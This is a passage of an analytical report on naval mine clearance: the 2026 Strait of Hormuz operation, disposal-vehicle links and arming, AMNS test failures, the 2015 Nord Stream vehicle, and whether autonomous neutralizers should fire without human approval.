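In late August, CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, announced that American forces had cleared Iran's mines from the internationally recognized shipping lanes (Schuler, 2026, *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran's Mines From Strait of Hormuz*). President Trump made the broader claim that "all the mines" in the strait's international waters were gone (i24NEWS, 2026, *US conducted secret four-month mission to clear Iranian mines*). A senior Iranian official replied that only Tehran knew where all the mines were.

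Cooper's claim is easier to support because it covers less water. Shipping executives and security advisers told the *Financial Times* they were confident about the southern part near Oman, where American forces were directing merchant ships, but there was less certainty about the rest. Even within the lanes, "cleared" may not mean free of mines, since American doctrine defines clearing as reducing the risk to an acceptable level. By late October, US forces said they had helped more than 3,000 ships through and kept the lanes clear, according to Israel National News' *CENTCOM chief declares* (2026). That traffic is good evidence about the lanes but weak evidence about the water on either side.

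Britain and France had planned a separate mission that could check the work. Schuler (2026), in *UK Minehunting Force Arrives in Middle East*, reported in June that European leaders wanted the mission to include "verification of demining", and that shipping associations considered independent checks necessary before owners and insurers would trust the route. The support ship RFA *Lyme Bay* brought more than 270 people, including over 100 Royal Navy specialists in mine warfare, diving and explosive disposal. A crew that is verifying a route can report a mine without destroying it, so the mission would need a rule about who decides what to do about the mine, but any such rule isn't public.

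#### Who approved the explosions

Stephen doesn't identify anyone who approved an individual demolition. Cooper announced the overall result but may not have approved each charge. Under the usual American arrangement, the authority would have passed down through the navy commander and the mine countermeasures commander to the teams. A diver working from an inflatable boat at night would have struggled to show a distant officer the object, so the team leader may have had advance permission to destroy anything the diver recognized as a mine. That is a guess, and a covert mission close to Iran might equally have had unusually strict controls.

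The threat of new mines continued after the announcement. Fletcher reported that an American warplane destroyed an Iranian uncrewed boat in the strait on 29 November. On 4 December, Schuler (2026), in *U.S. Destroys Second Iranian Mine-Laying Drone as Hormuz Threat Persists*, reported that the United States had destroyed another. American doctrine also counts attacks on minelayers as mine countermeasures, but mine-clearing forces don't normally carry them out. The joint force commander considers minelayers for the same target lists as other enemy equipment, so the officer who approves destroying a mine on the seabed would not normally give the order to sink a minelayer.

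## Arming, firing and losing the link

After an officer orders a mine destroyed, the crew must arm the charge and then fire it. Arming removes the safeguards that keep the charge from going off by accident. Because arming and firing are separate steps, an armed vehicle can wait beside a mine while the operator takes a last look, and one mistaken command should not be enough to cause an explosion. A one-shot neutralizer normally receives commands through the same cable that sends back the picture, so if the cable breaks, the operator loses both.

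### From the order to the explosion

A disposal charge is near people most of the time, whether in a ship's magazine, on deck or aboard a helicopter. The American safety standard for fuzes, MIL-STD-1316, requires at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent arming on its own. A different physical condition must release each feature, so that a single accident, such as a fall on deck, cannot release both. The standard also requires that a weapon arm only after it has travelled a safe distance from whoever launched it. Navies seldom publish how a particular disposal vehicle meets such rules.

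Arming the charge later means that fewer mishaps can involve a live charge. HMS *Cattistock*'s operator, for example, waited until the mine was on the sonar screen before arming. However, late arming protects only against accidents with the vehicle's own charge, not against the mine exploding. The mine that destroyed HMS *Brocklesby*'s vehicle went off without any firing command.

Some safeguards can block a valid order. The US Navy's Airborne Mine Neutralization System (AMNS) lowers Archerfish neutralizers into the water from a helicopter. Its safety interlocks prevent attacks on mines near the surface, because the blast could hit the helicopter with fragments and water, according to *MH-60S*, a 2015 assessment by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E). An operator who has correctly identified such a mine and has permission to destroy it must still leave it for a disposal team from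 another unit. DOT&E concluded that this limit excluded most of the mines in the Navy's threat scenarios.

A charge in an uncertain state is itself a problem. During trials in 2015, one AMNS neutralizer failed to launch on command. It was inert, but if the system had been carrying live rounds, the crew would have had to drop the whole launching system into the sea.

If commands stop arriving, a charge on a timer, like *Cattistock*'s cutter, still explodes. A charge that needs a signal to fire, like the PAP's, does not, and a neutralizer that fires only on a command through its cable should not either. A navy that wants a person to be able to stop the explosion until the last moment needs a charge that fires only on command.

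The designer also has to decide what the vehicle does when it loses the link. It could stay where it is until the battery runs out, sink, float to the surface or try to return. A vehicle on the surface is easier to find but may drift into a shipping lane. One that sinks stays near the mine and becomes another contact for the next sonar crew to investigate. Makers rarely publish which of these their vehicles do. They also rarely say whether the charge returns to a safe state by itself, and if it doesn't, a vehicle that can't receive a firing command may still be carrying an armed charge.

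### What the cable provides and how it fails

While the cable works, the operator has live video and can hold fire immediately, so approval can come seconds before firing, and both decisions can be based on the same view of the object.

A cable can snag on rocks, wreckage or the mine's mooring, and a sharp edge or a ship's propeller can cut it. Faulty equipment can also break the link, as *Brocklesby*'s crew found with their defective cable spools. The thin fibre of a one-shot neutralizer generally can't be used to haul the vehicle back.

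The fibre can also run out while the vehicle is hovering in place. Suppose a ship and a hovering neutralizer are 1,000 metres apart, with 2,000 metres of fibre available, and a current of half a metre per second (about one knot) flows across the line between them. If the loose fibre drifted freely, its middle would be about 870 metres downstream after 29 minutes, and the spool would be empty. In practice, tension in the fibre and friction with the seabed would slow the drift, but they would also make a snag or a break more likely. An operator who spends a long time studying a doubtful object may therefore lose the link.

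### Tests of the helicopter-launched system

AMNS has the fullest public record of lost links. Its operator works much as a shipboard operator does, but from a hovering helicopter that can carry up to four neutralizers, according to DOT&E's 2004 assessment, *Airborne Mine Neutralization System (AMNS)*.

An earlier version used SeaFox from a larger helicopter, the MH-53E. In development tests, it did not meet the requirements for mine neutralization, reliability or operation in strong currents. Its sponsor lowered the minimum requirements in January 2003. In a short assessment in April 2004, the system met the lower requirements for neutralization and reliability, but it was not tested in strong currents.

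The Archerfish version flies on the smaller MH-60S. In spring 2014, the Navy tested it from a base in Virginia against inert moored and bottom mines, only in weak currents. According to DOT&E's *MH-60S* for the 2014 fiscal year, attack runs failed most often because the fibre-optic link was lost. The Navy attributed these failures to sand and shells on the seabed. DOT&E replied that nobody had yet established the root cause, and that the Navy could expect to operate over similar seabeds anyway.

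DOT&E found in 2015 that the system also lost the link in fairly benign conditions, so a coarse seabed can't be the whole explanation. But in the earlier tests, failures were most common against targets on the bottom, which suggests that the seabed contributed.

In the 2015 trials, helicopter crews launched 107 inert neutralizers at 66 targets, or about 1.6 per target. Because the rounds were inert, this ratio does not measure how many rounds it takes to destroy a mine. Crews may also have repeated some launches for reasons other than failure.

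A better measure is neutralizer reliability, the share of launched neutralizers that give the operator a chance to identify and neutralize a mine. DOT&E's *MH-60S* for fiscal year 2016 reports an average of 65%, against a requirement of 85%. The table shows what the two figures imply if failures are independent and every neutralizer that works destroys its mine.

| | Required: 85% | Measured: 65% |
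|---|---|---|
| Average launches per mine | 1.18 | 1.54 |
| Launches for 100 mines | 118 | 154 |
| Chance that the first two neutralizers both fail | 2% | 12% |
| Helicopter loads of four for 100 mines | 30 | 39 |

Lost fibre accounts for only part of the 35% that failed. The true number of rounds needed could also be higher, because a working neutralizer may still miss the explosive in the mine. The 10% failure rate that Kady and colleagues assumed for Archerfish now looks optimistic. It is also doubtful that successive rounds fail independently, because if something on the seabed cut the first fibre, it may well cut the second.

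The extra flights are harder to fit in than they appear in the table. DOT&E estimated that a helicopter equipped for AMNS had only a 50% chance of completing three 2.5-hour flights in a day without a serious failure, even before counting faults in AMNS itself. In some conditions, the laser system that finds mines near the surface also flags many harmless objects, which adds to the work. The 2014 assessment warned that checking these objects uses up neutralizers.

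A lost link also interrupts the authorization. If the operator loses the picture before identifying the object, there is nothing yet to approve. If the operator loses it afterwards, the next neutralizer has to find the object again, and the operator should confirm that it is the same one before firing under the earlier order. According to DOT&E's assessment, such repeated attempts lengthened missions. They probably also tempt crews to rush the confirmation.

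The Navy disputed the general verdict. It declared AMNS operational in November 2016, before completing the usual operational tests, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Acquisition of the Navy's Mine Countermeasures Mission Package* (2018). Two weeks later, Gilmore, then the head of DOT&E, told a Senate committee that AMNS had not shown it could neutralize mines in even moderate currents (*The Navy's Littoral Combat Ship Program*, 2016). The Navy told the Inspector General that AMNS had met or exceeded its main requirements in tests, but DOT&E considered the Navy's 2015 results incorrect because the Navy had left out some of the data. Officials also said that the training squadrons using AMNS had reported no problems, which is weaker evidence than a count of failed launches.

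The 65% figure is about ten years old, and it isn't clear whether AMNS has improved. DOT&E's *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)*, for fiscal year 2025, reports that the Navy has since supplied some fleet data, but too little for DOT&E to judge the system, and that the Navy does not intend to carry out the missing evaluation. Military Times' *The US has counter-mine ships homeported in the Middle East* (2026) reports that ships carrying AMNS replaced four older minehunters in 2025.

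### The armed vehicle beside Nord Stream, 2015

On 6 November 2015, during a routine annual survey, Nord Stream found a munition close to Line 2 of its gas pipeline between Russia and Germany. The object lay in Sweden's exclusive economic zone, about 120 kilometres from the island of Gotland (Nord Stream, 2015). The company informed the Swedish authorities.

The object was an uncrewed vehicle that appeared to carry a charge for destroying mines. Jesper Stolpe, a spokesman for the Swedish Armed Forces, told Radio Sweden that it could damage the pipeline and cause a leak. But the wire needed to steer it and set off the charge had been cut, so Stolpe considered it fairly harmless and no danger to the pipeline or merchant ships at that point. The University of Plymouth's *Armed Mine Disposal Vehicle Found Near Gas Pipeline in the Baltic Sea* (2015), which relays the interview, puts the find a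 few kilometres east of the island of Öland. That is probably too close to shore for a find in the economic zone, which begins where the territorial sea ends, normally about 22 kilometres from the coast.

By 11 November, Nord Stream had stopped the gas in one of its two lines while the Swedish military dealt with the vehicle, according to Marine Technology News' *Baltic Sea Pipeline Gas Flow Cut Due to Munitions Discovery* (2015). The next day the company announced that the Swedes had cleared it and that Line 2 was carrying gas again. Stopping the gas was sensible even if Stolpe was right about the wire, because the cut cable prevented anyone from sending a firing command but didn't show that the charge was safe to move.

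#### What type it was and who owned it

The early reports agree on the kind of vehicle but don't name a model. *ROV with explosives seen near Nord Stream pipeline* (Corner, 2015) describes an expendable mine-clearance vehicle that blows up along with its target. According to *Explosive-Laden Drone Found Near Nord Stream Pipeline* (Pipeline Technology Journal), the Swedish military ruled out sabotage but had not established the vehicle's nationality, because many countries use similar ones.

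The dispute over who owned the vehicle grew after explosions ruptured the Nord Stream pipelines in late September 2022 and Russia blamed the West. On 10 October, Sergei Kupriyanov, a spokesman for the Russian gas company Gazprom, said on state television that the object found in 2015 was a NATO SeaFox, recovered from a depth of about 40 metres and made safe. Offshore Engineer's *Gazprom*, a reprinted Reuters report, notes that Gazprom owned 51% of the pipeline's operator. The remarks it quotes include no evidence of who owned the vehicle.

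Fakenews.pl, a Polish fact-checking site, agrees that the vehicle was a SeaFox but attributes it to Sweden, which was not a NATO member in 2015. Citing a statement by the Swedish Armed Forces, it reports that the steering cable was damaged during exercises and that the loss of control automatically disarmed the charge. If the Swedish military admitted losing the vehicle, its statement would be much better evidence than Gazprom's claim. But the account is second-hand, and it claims much more than Stolpe said at the time.

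It is well established that an armed, expendable disposal vehicle with a cut cable lay beside the pipeline. It was probably a SeaFox, since Gazprom and the fact-checkers both identify it as one despite their opposite aims, although the fact-checkers may have accepted Gazprom's description. Its owner is disputed, but the evidence favours Sweden over NATO, and none of it suggests an attack on the pipeline.

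Only Fakenews.pl reports that the charge disarmed automatically, which is the most important technical detail in this account. Stolpe's explanation requires only that the charge could not receive a command, while Fakenews.pl's version requires a mechanism that detects the loss of control and makes the charge safe. The difference would matter to a diver approaching the vehicle.

### Approving a target without a cable

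A vehicle without a cable has nothing to snag and can work much farther from its operator. But seawater absorbs ordinary radio signals within a very short distance, so the vehicle, once submerged, has to communicate mainly by sound, which carries far less information.

An acoustic link carrying 5 kilobits per second would take 80 seconds to send a 50-kilobyte still picture, which contains 400 kilobits. Even a modest video stream of 500 kilobits per second would need a link 100 times faster. If a quarter of all transmitted data were lost and the vehicle had to resend it, the picture would take about 107 seconds. Without losses, shrinking the picture to 10 kilobytes would cut the time to 16 seconds but remove fine detail.

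A sharp still can be enough to identify an object, as in the US Navy's 2002 experiment, but an operator who wants to see the object's other side would have to request another picture and wait another 80 seconds. Sending one still of each of the 210 contacts in the example channel would occupy the link for nearly five hours.

Commands need much less capacity than pictures. A 100-bit message takes a fiftieth of a second to send, and sound travels a kilometre through water in about two-thirds of a second, so an officer can approve or cancel a shot quickly over a link that is far too slow for video. But if the operator takes 30 seconds to decide, the picture used for the decision is nearly two minutes old when the approval arrives. In that time, a vehicle that failed to hold its position in a current of a quarter of a metre per second would have drifted about 28 metres, far enough to lose sight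 of the object in most coastal water.

#### Surfacing or using a boat

The vehicle could instead surface and send its pictures by radio. The operator would get sharper pictures, and perhaps a recording of the whole inspection, but the vehicle would have to leave the object. At one metre per second, it would take a minute to rise from a depth of 60 metres and another to return, and it might need five more minutes to find the object again. If the decision took 30 seconds, the picture would be about seven and a half minutes old at the moment of firing. The officer could not cancel the order by radio during the last six minutes.

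A surface boat can relay messages instead. If the vehicle's cable runs to the boat, the operator keeps live video as long as both the cable and the boat's radio link work. If the boat and vehicle communicate by sound, the operator gets the same slow pictures as before, but the ship can be much farther away. The US Navy plans to launch Barracuda from an uncrewed boat.

The radio link can be the weak point. Gilmore told the Senate committee that poor line-of-sight communications forced the Navy's newer mine-clearing ships to divide a shipping channel into a series of areas so each ship could stay within range of its vehicles. That was ten years ago, and the Navy has since been working to extend the range, but a small boat's low antenna will always limit how far line-of-sight radio can reach.

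These are the results for the same example, with the radio delay left out because it is short:

| Link | Age of the picture at firing | Can the officer still cancel? |
|---|---|---|
| Cable to the ship | Under a second | Yes, until firing, while the cable holds |
| Sound to the ship | About 2 minutes | Yes, if a short message gets through |
| Surfacing to use radio | About 7.5 minutes | Not by radio in the last 6 minutes |
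| Boat with a cable to the vehicle | About a second | Yes, while the cable and radio both work |
| Boat that relays sound | About 2 minutes | Yes, if both links work |

### When an approval goes out of date

An approval that was correct when the officer gave it may be wrong by the time the vehicle fires. A fishing boat moving at ten knots covers a nautical mile in six minutes. Divers may enter the water, a drifting mine may move, or a senior commander may decide to recover the mine for study. The vehicle may also return to a different object from the one in the picture. If the vehicle is connected by cable, the operator may notice some of these changes on the screen, and anyone who learns of the others can tell the operator to stop. If there is no cable, the crew needs rules about how long an approval lasts and what it covers.

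The crew could let an approval stand until somebody cancels it. If one acoustic message in five fails to arrive and the failures are independent, the chance that three cancellation messages all fail is 0.8%. But if the link is dead, or noise from the vehicle's own thrusters drowns out the signal, repeating the message won't help, and the vehicle will carry out the cancelled order.

Alternatively, the approval could lapse unless the officer keeps renewing it. If the link failed, the mine would then be left unexploded. But if the ship sent a renewal every 30 seconds and the vehicle stopped after missing three in a row, the same failure rate would needlessly end between 6% and 7% of six-minute runs. The vehicle would then have to wait for a new approval, which might mean sending another picture.

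Letting an approval lapse is usually less harmful than firing on an outdated one, because most mines can be left for another hour and a diver beside one may not survive the explosion. A lapse matters more when ships have to pass soon and can't be told to stop, or when each failed run uses up a scarce neutralizer.

An expiry time also helps when an officer sends a cancellation and hears nothing, because the officer can't tell whether the vehicle missed the message or the ship missed the reply. If the approval has no time limit, the crew must keep people away from the mine until it has found the vehicle or is sure that the vehicle can no longer fire. If the approval expires at 14:20 and the vehicle's clock is reliable, the crew knows that the vehicle won't act on the order after that time, though a diver would still have to treat its charge as live.

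The approval must also specify an object. Position alone is a poor description, because a boulder may lie a few metres from the mine. The officer could require the vehicle to match the approved picture and sonar measurements before firing, but the vehicle would then have to determine whether it had found the same object. With a live picture, the operator determines this. A vehicle that surfaces for approval and then dives again has to do so alone, even though a person identified the mine and gave the order.

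## Proposals to automate identification and the decision to fire

Software does part of the identification when a vehicle has to match an object to an approved picture without help. Several companies and navy officers want software to do much more. They usually call the result "autonomous", a word that can describe anything from steering a vehicle to firing its charge.

### What machines already do

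Much of the navigation is now automated. SeaFox, for example, can travel to a plotted position and find the object again automatically, and other vehicles can hold their position in a current.

Launch and recovery are becoming automatic too. VideoRay, which makes Defender, has built equipment that lets an uncrewed boat launch the vehicle, manage its tether and recover it. The equipment doesn't replace the operators, but VideoRay says in *Breaching the Barriers* (2026), an article it sponsored in Marine Technology News, that the boat can do this beyond the horizon while they stay at a safer distance.

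People and software already share classification. Kongsberg's SITAR software lists likely targets from sonar data while the search vehicle is under way, and Kongsberg says it also helps with the analysis afterwards. In November 2026, the American shipbuilder HII and the French company Thales announced an "autonomous end-to-end" demonstration. According to Seapower's *HII and Thales Successfully Demonstrate Expeditionary PathMaster's Autonomous End-to-End MCM* (2026), an underwater vehicle searched by itself, and recognition software then helped operators classify and locate mine-like objects. A remotely operated vehicle found the objects again for visual identification. The companies do not describe an explosion or an automated decision to fire.

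In most systems that navies and manufacturers have described publicly, a person still makes the final identification, decides what to do about the mine and orders the shot.

### Four ways to divide the work

| Arrangement | What the machine does | What the person knows when approving |
|---|---|---|
| Manual firing | Moves the vehicle and holds it in place | What the live picture shows, up to the moment of firing |
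| Proposal and approval | Labels the object and sends a request to fire | The label, and whatever pictures or measurements came with it |
| Veto | Labels the object, sends a warning and fires after a delay | The same, if the warning arrives in time, and otherwise nothing about this object |
| Advance approval | Finds, labels and fires at anything that fits the order | The area, the expected types of mine and the software's test results, but nothing about this object |

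With manual firing, the operator can look at an object from another side if unsure what it is. Murky water limits what the operator sees, but software does not filter it.

A person asked to approve software's proposals gets less information from a single still picture with a box around the object than from live video, and the label "mine" already suggests an answer. Unless the crew arranges to check the objects that the software dismissed, the person never sees them, so the approval step can stop a false alarm but cannot catch a mine that the software missed.

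A veto works only if the officer receives the warning and answers in time. If no veto arrives, the vehicle fires, whether the officer agreed, was busy with another vehicle, or never got the warning because the link had failed. In the earlier example, a still picture took 80 seconds to arrive over the slow acoustic link, so a vehicle that allowed 60 seconds for a veto would fire before the officer had the whole picture.

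Under advance approval, an officer might allow a vehicle to destroy any moored mine of a known type within a marked area until 18:00. The officer may have good reasons, such as intelligence that the enemy laid mines there and that no friendly divers are nearby. British crews in Iraq in 2003 also fired at objects they couldn't see, but they had a particular sonar contact to consider each time and could treat one near a pipeline differently.

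Influence sweeping is an older form of advance approval, but it has a safeguard that an automatic disposal vehicle lacks. Sweeping does nothing to an oil drum, because the drum has no sensors to trigger. A disposal vehicle carries its own explosive and can blow up a drum, a cable or a diver.

### Barracuda

The US Navy's newest neutralizer programme is Barracuda. Raytheon (2018), the only bidder, announced an $83 million contract to design, test and deploy it by November 2022, with options that could bring the total to about $363 million. The company described an expendable, autonomous vehicle that would identify and neutralize bottom, near-surface and drifting mines. *Mine Warfare Programs*, a set of Navy slides by George (2020), instead described a "semi-autonomous" weapon against near-surface mines.

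Seapower has published the fullest account of a run. A towed sonar detects a suspected mine, and the launching craft sends out a 26-pound (12-kilogram) vehicle driven by four small water jets. The vehicle releases a communications buoy and receives updated positions through the tether that connects them. As the vehicle gets close, a sonar and camera in its nose let an operator confirm the mine. The vehicle then goes to the mine and explodes.

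Seapower adds that the operator has this role "for now", which suggests that somebody involved expects the confirmation to become automatic. Seapower doesn't say whether the phrase came from Raytheon or the Navy, or what might replace the operator.

In 2024, Raytheon tested a production-representative vehicle in simulated sea states and currents at the Navy's Carderock research centre. The vehicle detected a target, tracked it and held position on it without help, according to ASDNews' *Raytheon Completes Hydrodynamic Testing for the Barracuda Mine Neutralization System* (2024). These tests were mainly about control, and holding position beside an object does not show that the vehicle can tell a mine from a boulder.

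In July 2025, Raytheon announced Barracuda's first untethered trial, held in Narragansett Bay, Rhode Island. According to the company's statement, carried by Seapower (2025), the vehicle navigated, communicated, and detected and identified targets by itself. The statement also describes the system as having a "man-in-the-loop delivering a final decision for neutralization". Here the vehicle proposes a target and a person approves its destruction, whereas in the earlier account the operator confirms the mine from the camera. The difference may only be one of wording, but if it is real, Raytheon has moved identification to the vehicle.

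It isn't clear what "untethered" meant in the bay trial. If the vehicle had no line to the launching craft but kept its line to the buoy, an operator could still have had live video by radio. If it had no line at all, the operator would have had to rely on acoustic signals or wait for it to surface. Raytheon didn't report the number of runs or the error rate, so the trial shows only that the vehicle can identify some targets.

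The schedule has slipped repeatedly. In 2024, Raytheon expected low-rate production in 2027. By July 2025, it was aiming for low-rate production and a first operational capability by 2030. A Navy forecast reproduced in HigherGov's *Barracuda Mine Neutralization* lists a production award of $100 million to $250 million for around the first quarter of 2028.

None of these accounts mentions an option to fire without approval. The Navy budget documents quoted in Inside Defense's *Navy mulling Barracuda accelerated acquisition designation* concern the vehicle's size and the uncrewed boat that will launch it. Navies don't always publish a weapon's operating modes, so the omission is only weak evidence that no such option exists.

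### Who has proposed removing the approval

Calls for mine identification on board the vehicle are common, but explicit proposals to fire without a person's approval are rare. Some statements that sound like such proposals are about something else.

The idea of automating disposal is at least twenty years old. The Office of Naval Research's *Organic MCM* scheduled "semi-autonomous neutralization of sea mines" to transfer to a Navy programme in fiscal year 2007. In 2016, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended a three-year, $60 million trial of uncrewed mine-clearing vehicles, according to Inside Defense's *Board recommends LCS program conduct evaluation anti-mine tech*. The board complained that vehicles collected the data, people at a command centre processed it, and a separate mission then had to return to clear the mines.

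About a year later, AFCEA's *Full Speed Ahead For Autonomous Countermine Technologies* described Navy engineers, in its own words, as creating platforms "that take humans out of the mission loop". Jason Stack, the Navy research officer interviewed in the article, wanted something more limited, saying that a machine must know when it is in unfamiliar surroundings and needs human help.

Captain Robert Baughman, a serving officer who directed mine warfare at a Navy development centre, came closer to the proposal in February 2021. Seapower's *Mine Warfare Director* reports that he told a conference that with onboard processing and advanced target recognition, "we can neutralize the mine immediately". That would leave little time for anyone to approve a shot, but Baughman was comparing it with a 20-hour mission followed by 20 hours of analysis, and he may have counted a shot after a quick approval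 as immediate.

In 2026, during the war with Iran, Navy officers asked for single vehicles that could analyse and identify a mine without conferring with headquarters, according to Defense Daily's *Mine Countermeasure Systems Need To Be Self-Contained, Have Onboard Data Analysis*. That request covers identification and could still leave an officer on a nearby ship to approve the shot. Norway's navy, its defence research establishment and Kongsberg are developing what Kongsberg's *Maritime Mine Counter Measures* calls a "fully autonomous" capability, including disposal systems that uncrewed boats will launch. Kongsberg describes crewed and uncrewed craft working as a team, so "fully autonomous" may not refer to the firing decision.

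#### SIGURD

The most direct proposal comes from the American company Vatn Systems, which in July 2026 launched SIGURD, a small underwater vehicle with one version for finding mines and another for destroying them. *Vatn Systems Launches Autonomous Mine Countermeasure System* (Marine Technology News, 2026) reports that operators can choose between "a fully autonomous engagement mode" and a human in the loop. Vatn said SIGURD had detected and intercepted inert mines in tests, and expected it to be ready for use within the year. *Vatn Systems unveils SIGURD modular mine countermeasure system* (Singsit, 2026) adds that it is in testing with government customers.

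Even the fully autonomous mode works on "confirmed targets". According to GlobalSpec's *New autonomous technology streamlines naval mine detection and disposal*, operators identify and confirm the target, and the vehicle then guides itself there and completes the engagement. If that is right, a person approves the object and the machine takes over only the approach and the firing. If software can confirm targets, the mode is a form of human approval given in advance.

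#### The Navy's 2026 competition

On 29 May 2026, the US Navy opened a $10 million competition with the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. The Navy asked for only one mode, rather than the choice of modes Vatn was advertising. The unit's *DIU, U.S. Navy Launch Mine Countermeasure Modernization Prize Challenge* (2026) gives speed and crew safety as the reasons for the competition.

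The Defense Innovation Unit's *MCM Modernization Prize Challenge* (2026) is open to systems that are "fully autonomous or tethered", but lists human-in-the-loop authorization as "required". This is ambiguous because the list is of features that the Navy calls highly desired. The descriptions of both engagement missions resolve the ambiguity by requiring each vehicle to send enough information for a person at an operations centre to identify the target and authorize the shot. The vehicle should do this over degraded links, with no more than three operator decisions per track.

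*Navy selects 3 companies to develop mine countermeasure technology* (Ceder, 2026) lists the winners as BeeX, BlackSea Technologies and Vatn. If Vatn entered SIGURD, the company that offers a fully autonomous mode won a prize in a competition that called for human approval. The mode is compatible with that requirement if customers can switch it off. In that case, a later change of policy might need little or no new hardware.

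### Recognizing a mine in a picture

Most of the recognition software that manufacturers describe works on sonar data. Few scores have been published for software that identifies mines in a disposal vehicle's camera images. Scores on sonar images can't be used instead, because sonar software learns outlines and acoustic shadows, whereas camera software has to handle silt, lost colour, glare from the lamp, and marine growth.

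The competition gives some idea of what the Navy will accept in a system it wants quickly. For finding bottom mines, the Navy prefers a probability of classification of at least 60% and a probability of false alarm of no more than 40%. If these figures applied to each object in the example channel, which has ten mines and 200 harmless objects, the software would flag six mines and 80 harmless objects, and dismiss four mines.

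A vehicle that fired at everything the software flagged would use 86 rounds, 80 of them on harmless objects. If an operator with the error rates used earlier checked each flagged contact first, the vehicle would fire about ten times, at nearly six mines and four harmless objects. The four mines the software dismissed would stay in the channel with or without this check. To find any of them, a person would have to look at some of the 124 dismissed contacts. Checking a quarter of those at random would turn up one missed mine on average.

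The competition's standard for engaging a bottom mine is stricter and requires a vehicle to reject 95% of seabed clutter. That would reduce the 80 false alarms to ten, about as many as the operator had in the earlier calculations. These are targets, and systems might do much better or worse. Competitors must also share the sensor data they collect on mine-like objects, which could give the Navy a common set of images for testing.

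A useful test set would need to include harmless objects as well as mines, in several kinds of water, and at sites not used in training. If the software were tested only at its training sites, it might score well by recognizing the sand there. Researchers could compare software with people by running it on the pictures shown to observers in the US Navy's 2002 experiment. Matching the observers' performance would show only that the software works on a few familiar objects.

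#### A classifier that asks a diver

Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre, are working on software that labels objects during a mission using camera and sonar data and refers uncertain cases to a diver. In an example from MIT's *Human-machine teaming dives underwater*, the software sends the diver a picture with a box drawn around a probable tyre. The diver can agree or point to another part of the picture.

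The project leader, Madeline Miller, thinks people are better at recognizing objects underwater, while machines have more endurance and computing power. The software may not recognize a tyre covered in mussels, for example. But sending the diver an uncompressed picture by sound would take tens of minutes, so the team is looking for the least information that is still useful.

The full exchange with the diver has not been tested. In tests with human divers in the Great Lakes, the divers carried a prototype navigation device but could not answer the software. The water was clear enough for cameras, which is an easier case than murky water. Caroline Keenan, a doctoral student on the team, is studying whether a program trained on camera images could teach a sonar program to recognize objects for which no sonar images exist. MIT gives no accuracy scores. The team was looking for a new sponsor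 as its internal funding ended.

Referring uncertain cases to a person works only if the software's confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong. If it gives a disguised mine a 98% chance of being a rock, it won't refer the object to anyone. A test should therefore count confident mistakes separately, because a diver never gets a chance to correct them. Stack's requirement that a machine detect when it is in unfamiliar conditions is harder to meet than a requirement for a high average score.

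### The case for automating the decision

#### Poor communications

A vehicle that needs approval at the moment of firing can't fire if it loses contact. An enemy may jam the radio or use the ship's transmissions to locate it. Barracuda's buoy gets a signal out of the water but doesn't prevent jamming or keep the ship from being located. Of the four arrangements, only advance approval lets a vehicle keep operating during a complete loss of contact without treating a lack of reply as approval.

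The vehicle can usually wait for human authorization. Waiting is much worse when ships have to land troops at dawn, or when the alternative is to send divers. If advance approval could have kept some of the Hormuz divers out of the water, the comparison should include the danger they faced as well as the danger of a wrong shot.

An unreliable communications link is still a poor reason to automate everywhere. In its own competition, the Navy assumes jamming but asks for human approval anyway, which suggests that its planners expect a compressed image and a short reply to get through at least some of the time.

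#### Speed

Supporters of combining the search and the explosion in a single trip predict large time savings. Defense Media Network quotes Randy Brandenburg of Raytheon's Seapower business as saying that work that took weeks or months would soon take days or hours. The Navy carried out such a trip in 2019, when an uncrewed boat found and classified a mine-like object, then deployed a second system to destroy it (Defense News, *The US Navy just had a major breakthrough with autonomous weapons*, 2019). According to slides by Taylor (2019), the trip was meant to show that an "automated detect-to-engagement sequence" was feasible.

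Approvals take very little of the total time. In the example channel, the crew fired about 20 times in about 50 hours. At 30 seconds for each decision, removing the approvals would save ten minutes. If each approval also needed a picture that took 80 seconds, removing them would save 37 minutes. If the vehicle had to surface each time, it would save about two and a half hours. By contrast, automatic analysis during Baughman's 20-hour mission might save most of the 20 hours that followed, even if a person approved every shot.

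Speed is a stronger argument for automation when one person supervises many vehicles. Defense News imagined a small group of operators overseeing packs of them. Suppose each vehicle sends requests at random times, on average once every 12 minutes, and each decision takes 30 seconds. With five vehicles, one operator is busy about a fifth of the time, and a request waits an average of four seconds. With 20 vehicles, the operator is busy 83% of the time and the average wait is about 75 seconds. With 24, the operator has no spare time and the queue keeps growing. Adding a second operator would be a simpler solution than removing the approval step.

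#### An object in a largely empty sea

One argument for automating identification and the decision to fire is that mines are objects, usually with no people nearby, so destroying a boulder by mistake only wastes a munition. This argument is strong in open water, where a navy could reasonably accept a higher error rate than for a weapon aimed at vehicles on a road.

The figures partly support this. The competition gives a vehicle its starting position with a circular error of 5 to 10 metres, so half of the targets should lie within that distance of the plotted point. At 10 metres, with normally distributed errors, about one target in 16 would be more than 20 metres away. But even in the more cluttered American class, at 40 harmless objects per square nautical mile, a circle with a radius of 20 metres has only about a 1.5% chance of containing one of them if they are scattered at random, so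 confusing the mine with a neighbouring object would be uncommon.

However, navies clear mines mainly where ships need to go, and those places tend to be busy. Harbour floors collect a lot of rubbish, and an enemy can deliberately put barrels beside the mines. The competition calls for tests with clutter placed among the mines.

### The case against

#### Cables, pipelines and wrecks

Even perfect identification would not settle whether a vehicle should fire, since someone may want a mine beside a pipeline moved before it is destroyed. Nobody disputed what the objects in the Fehmarn Belt were, so software that labelled every mine correctly would have made the same decision all 42 times.

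A commander can address much of this in the order, which can exclude a strip on either side of every charted cable and pipeline, keep vehicles away from wrecks, and ban explosions during a breeding season. A machine may follow such limits more reliably than a tired crew. But the location limits depend on accurate charts, and some wrecks and cables are missing from charts or plotted in the wrong place. An operator who sees an unexpected pipe in the image can stop, while a program that looks only for mines may ignore it.

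#### Divers and other vehicles

Divers and disposal vehicles sometimes work in the same clearance operation, as they did off Kuwait in 1991. A program can misclassify a diver's air cylinder as part of a mine, or identify the mine correctly and fail to detect the diver behind it. It could also attack another navy's disposal vehicle.

Assigning people and disposal vehicles separate areas and times reduces the danger, but this works less well for fishermen, recreational divers and an allied team that is running late. A live picture doesn't guarantee safety either, because a camera pointed at a mine may not show a diver a few metres to one side. A reliable way to stop every vehicle in the area may reduce this risk more than a careful look at each mine.

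#### Decoys

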